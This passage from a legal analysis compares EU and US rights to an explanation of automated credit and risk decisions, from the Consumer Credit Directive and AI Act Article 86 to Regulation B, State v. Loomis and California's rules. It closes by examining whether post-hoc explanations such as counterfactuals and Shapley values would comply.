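| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the check, a chance to respond, and a review | Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026 |
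| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision rests on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Uncertain |

The Consumer Credit Directive goes further than the GDPR by requiring a bank to explain a credit check even when only part of it is automated. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an officer approve the result. According to Górski, the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

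Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, grants a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans but too broad for other uses of a credit score. If a mortgage lender's staff make the final decision with the help of a score, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under either the directive or Article 22 of the GDPR, and Article 86 could then provide one.

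It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The EU adopted the AI amendments in its Digital Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendments had entered into force and had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring.

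Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on monitoring and remedies, while the postponed duties are in the chapter on high-risk systems. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation started on 2 August 2026 as planned. The argument for delay is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. This argument fits the purpose of the amendments better, but a cautious company would prepare for the right to apply from 2 August 2026. Prajescu and Confalonieri give a third date, August 2027, which was the original start for AI built into certain regulated products.

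Even if Article 86 already applies, people may not know that they can use it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, lists the changes to Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them. That duty is in the postponed chapter, so until it starts, a mortgage applicant might have a right to ask about an AI system without anyone having to tell him that one was used.

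### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR. Its version of Article 22 replaces the opening right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, which is how the CJEU read it in the SCHUFA case.

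The conditions look much like today's exceptions, but the Commission would widen one of them. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, an applicant refused credit can argue that a bank with credit officers did not need a network to make the decision. That argument would fail under the proposal, but the applicant could still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

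Another change could let companies reject or charge for requests from people who abuse their data rights for purposes other than protecting their data, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. A bank might accuse an applicant of this if he asks for an explanation in order to sue over the refusal. He could answer that the CJEU regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of the explanation.

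None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that this position includes simpler handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests, but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, as the Parliament records in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the present Article 22 and the rulings on it stand.

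### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an application must give the applicant its specific reasons or notice of the right to request them. The lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score.

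When a lender refuses credit based on a scoring system, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be factors that the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. This duty in American law thus requires lenders to state the cause of a refusal but not to justify it.

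The commentary also allows very short answers. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. For the man with an income of 2, the notice could therefore consist of the word "income". This would be accurate, but he would almost certainly conclude that he earned too little. If the bank used the sample form's phrase about income being insufficient for the amount requested, the notice would be false.

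To pick the main reasons, a lender needs something to compare the applicant with. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for points scores, one of which is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. The loan network does not give separate points for income and debt, but the bank can use Shapley values in a similar way. If the baseline is a debt-free person who just passes with an income of 0.75 and a score of 1.5, our applicant's income lowers his score by 0.5 and his debt makes no difference, so income is the reason. If the baseline is someone with no income and no debt, his income adds 1, and the bank would find no reason to refuse him. A baseline that is acceptable in a research paper may therefore be useless for a legal notice.

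In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, took the view that failing to understand its own model does not excuse a lender. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that lenders may not choose the closest reason on the sample form if it does not reflect the real one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

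The standing of these circulars is now doubtful. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would rely less on guidance. A lender that uses a network still has to give specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. But the lender can be less certain how strictly the bureau will examine the methods used to produce those reasons.

### A warning instead of an explanation

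Outside credit decisions, Americans may get much less of an explanation. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report contained scores from COMPAS, the secret risk assessment program, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

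Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its calculation secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that he could check the questionnaire against public records and his own knowledge, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

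The Wisconsin court did impose limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves. Any report that includes the scores must carry a written warning to the judge that, among other things, the company keeps the weights secret, the scores are based on group data, and some studies have questioned how the program treats minorities.

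A warning may make a judge more careful, but it gives the defendant nothing to contest. Checking the answers isn't enough either, because a defendant may be unable to show that an incorrect answer changed the score, as happened to Glenn Rodríguez. An Austrian customer who is refused a €10 phone contract, as CK was, can ask a court to examine the secret calculation. Loomis went to prison without being able to get his examined. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a judge gave reasons for Loomis's sentence and nobody gave reasons for CK's refusal. Still, the Wisconsin court could have inspected the formula in confidence, and it dealt with the secrecy by requiring a warning instead.

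### California's rules

California has come closest to the European approach. The state's privacy agency completed rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions are those about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if she can interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

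A business has to tell people about the technology before using it, and in many cases must let them opt out or appeal to a human. On request, it must explain the logic well enough for a person to understand how the technology processed their data to reach its output. This is similar to what the CJEU requires, except that the business may withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a court or regulator.

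California's rules mention lending, but they will give loan applicants limited help because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, including much of what banks hold about their customers. A Californian who is refused a bank loan will therefore usually have to rely on the federal right to specific reasons. The state rules are likely to matter more to people rejected by an employer or landlord.

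### Would a post-hoc explanation comply?

A bank could satisfy most of these duties with a neural network and a post-hoc explanation, if it has checked the explanation on the network itself. In the EU, a tested counterfactual and a list of the data used would probably be enough for now. Heat maps and tables of Shapley values alone would be risky, because most applicants could not understand them. Reasons written by a language model would be easy to read, but the bank would have to test them too.

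The same explanation may not work in both legal systems. For the woman with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.125, the nearest counterfactual was to earn less. Yet compared with an approved person who has the same income and no debt, her debt lowers her score by 0.625 and her income makes no difference. An American notice that mentioned only income would arguably leave out the principal reason. A counterfactual search finds the smallest change that would get her approved, while Regulation B requires the bank to tell her what counted against her. A bank that operates in both places should calculate the two separately.

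Applicants can rarely check any of this themselves. CK knew that something was wrong because her good score did not fit the refusal. If the agency had sent her a plausible but false explanation, she might have accepted it. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare simple explanations, partly to avoid revealing trade secrets to a court or regulator. The advice is sensible, and clearer letters would help applicants, but a company that sends a convincing letter may never have to show anyone whether it is true.

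A European data protection authority could check whether the counterfactual in our applicant's letter is true. It can demand all the information it needs for its investigations, and its staff must keep that information confidential. An official could test the counterfactual on the version of the network that refused him, and do the same for a random sample of other letters. If one in twenty letters contained a false counterfactual, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This works only if the bank keeps its old models and records. The GDPR already requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they process personal data lawfully and transparently, so the authority could begin by asking for the bank's own test results.
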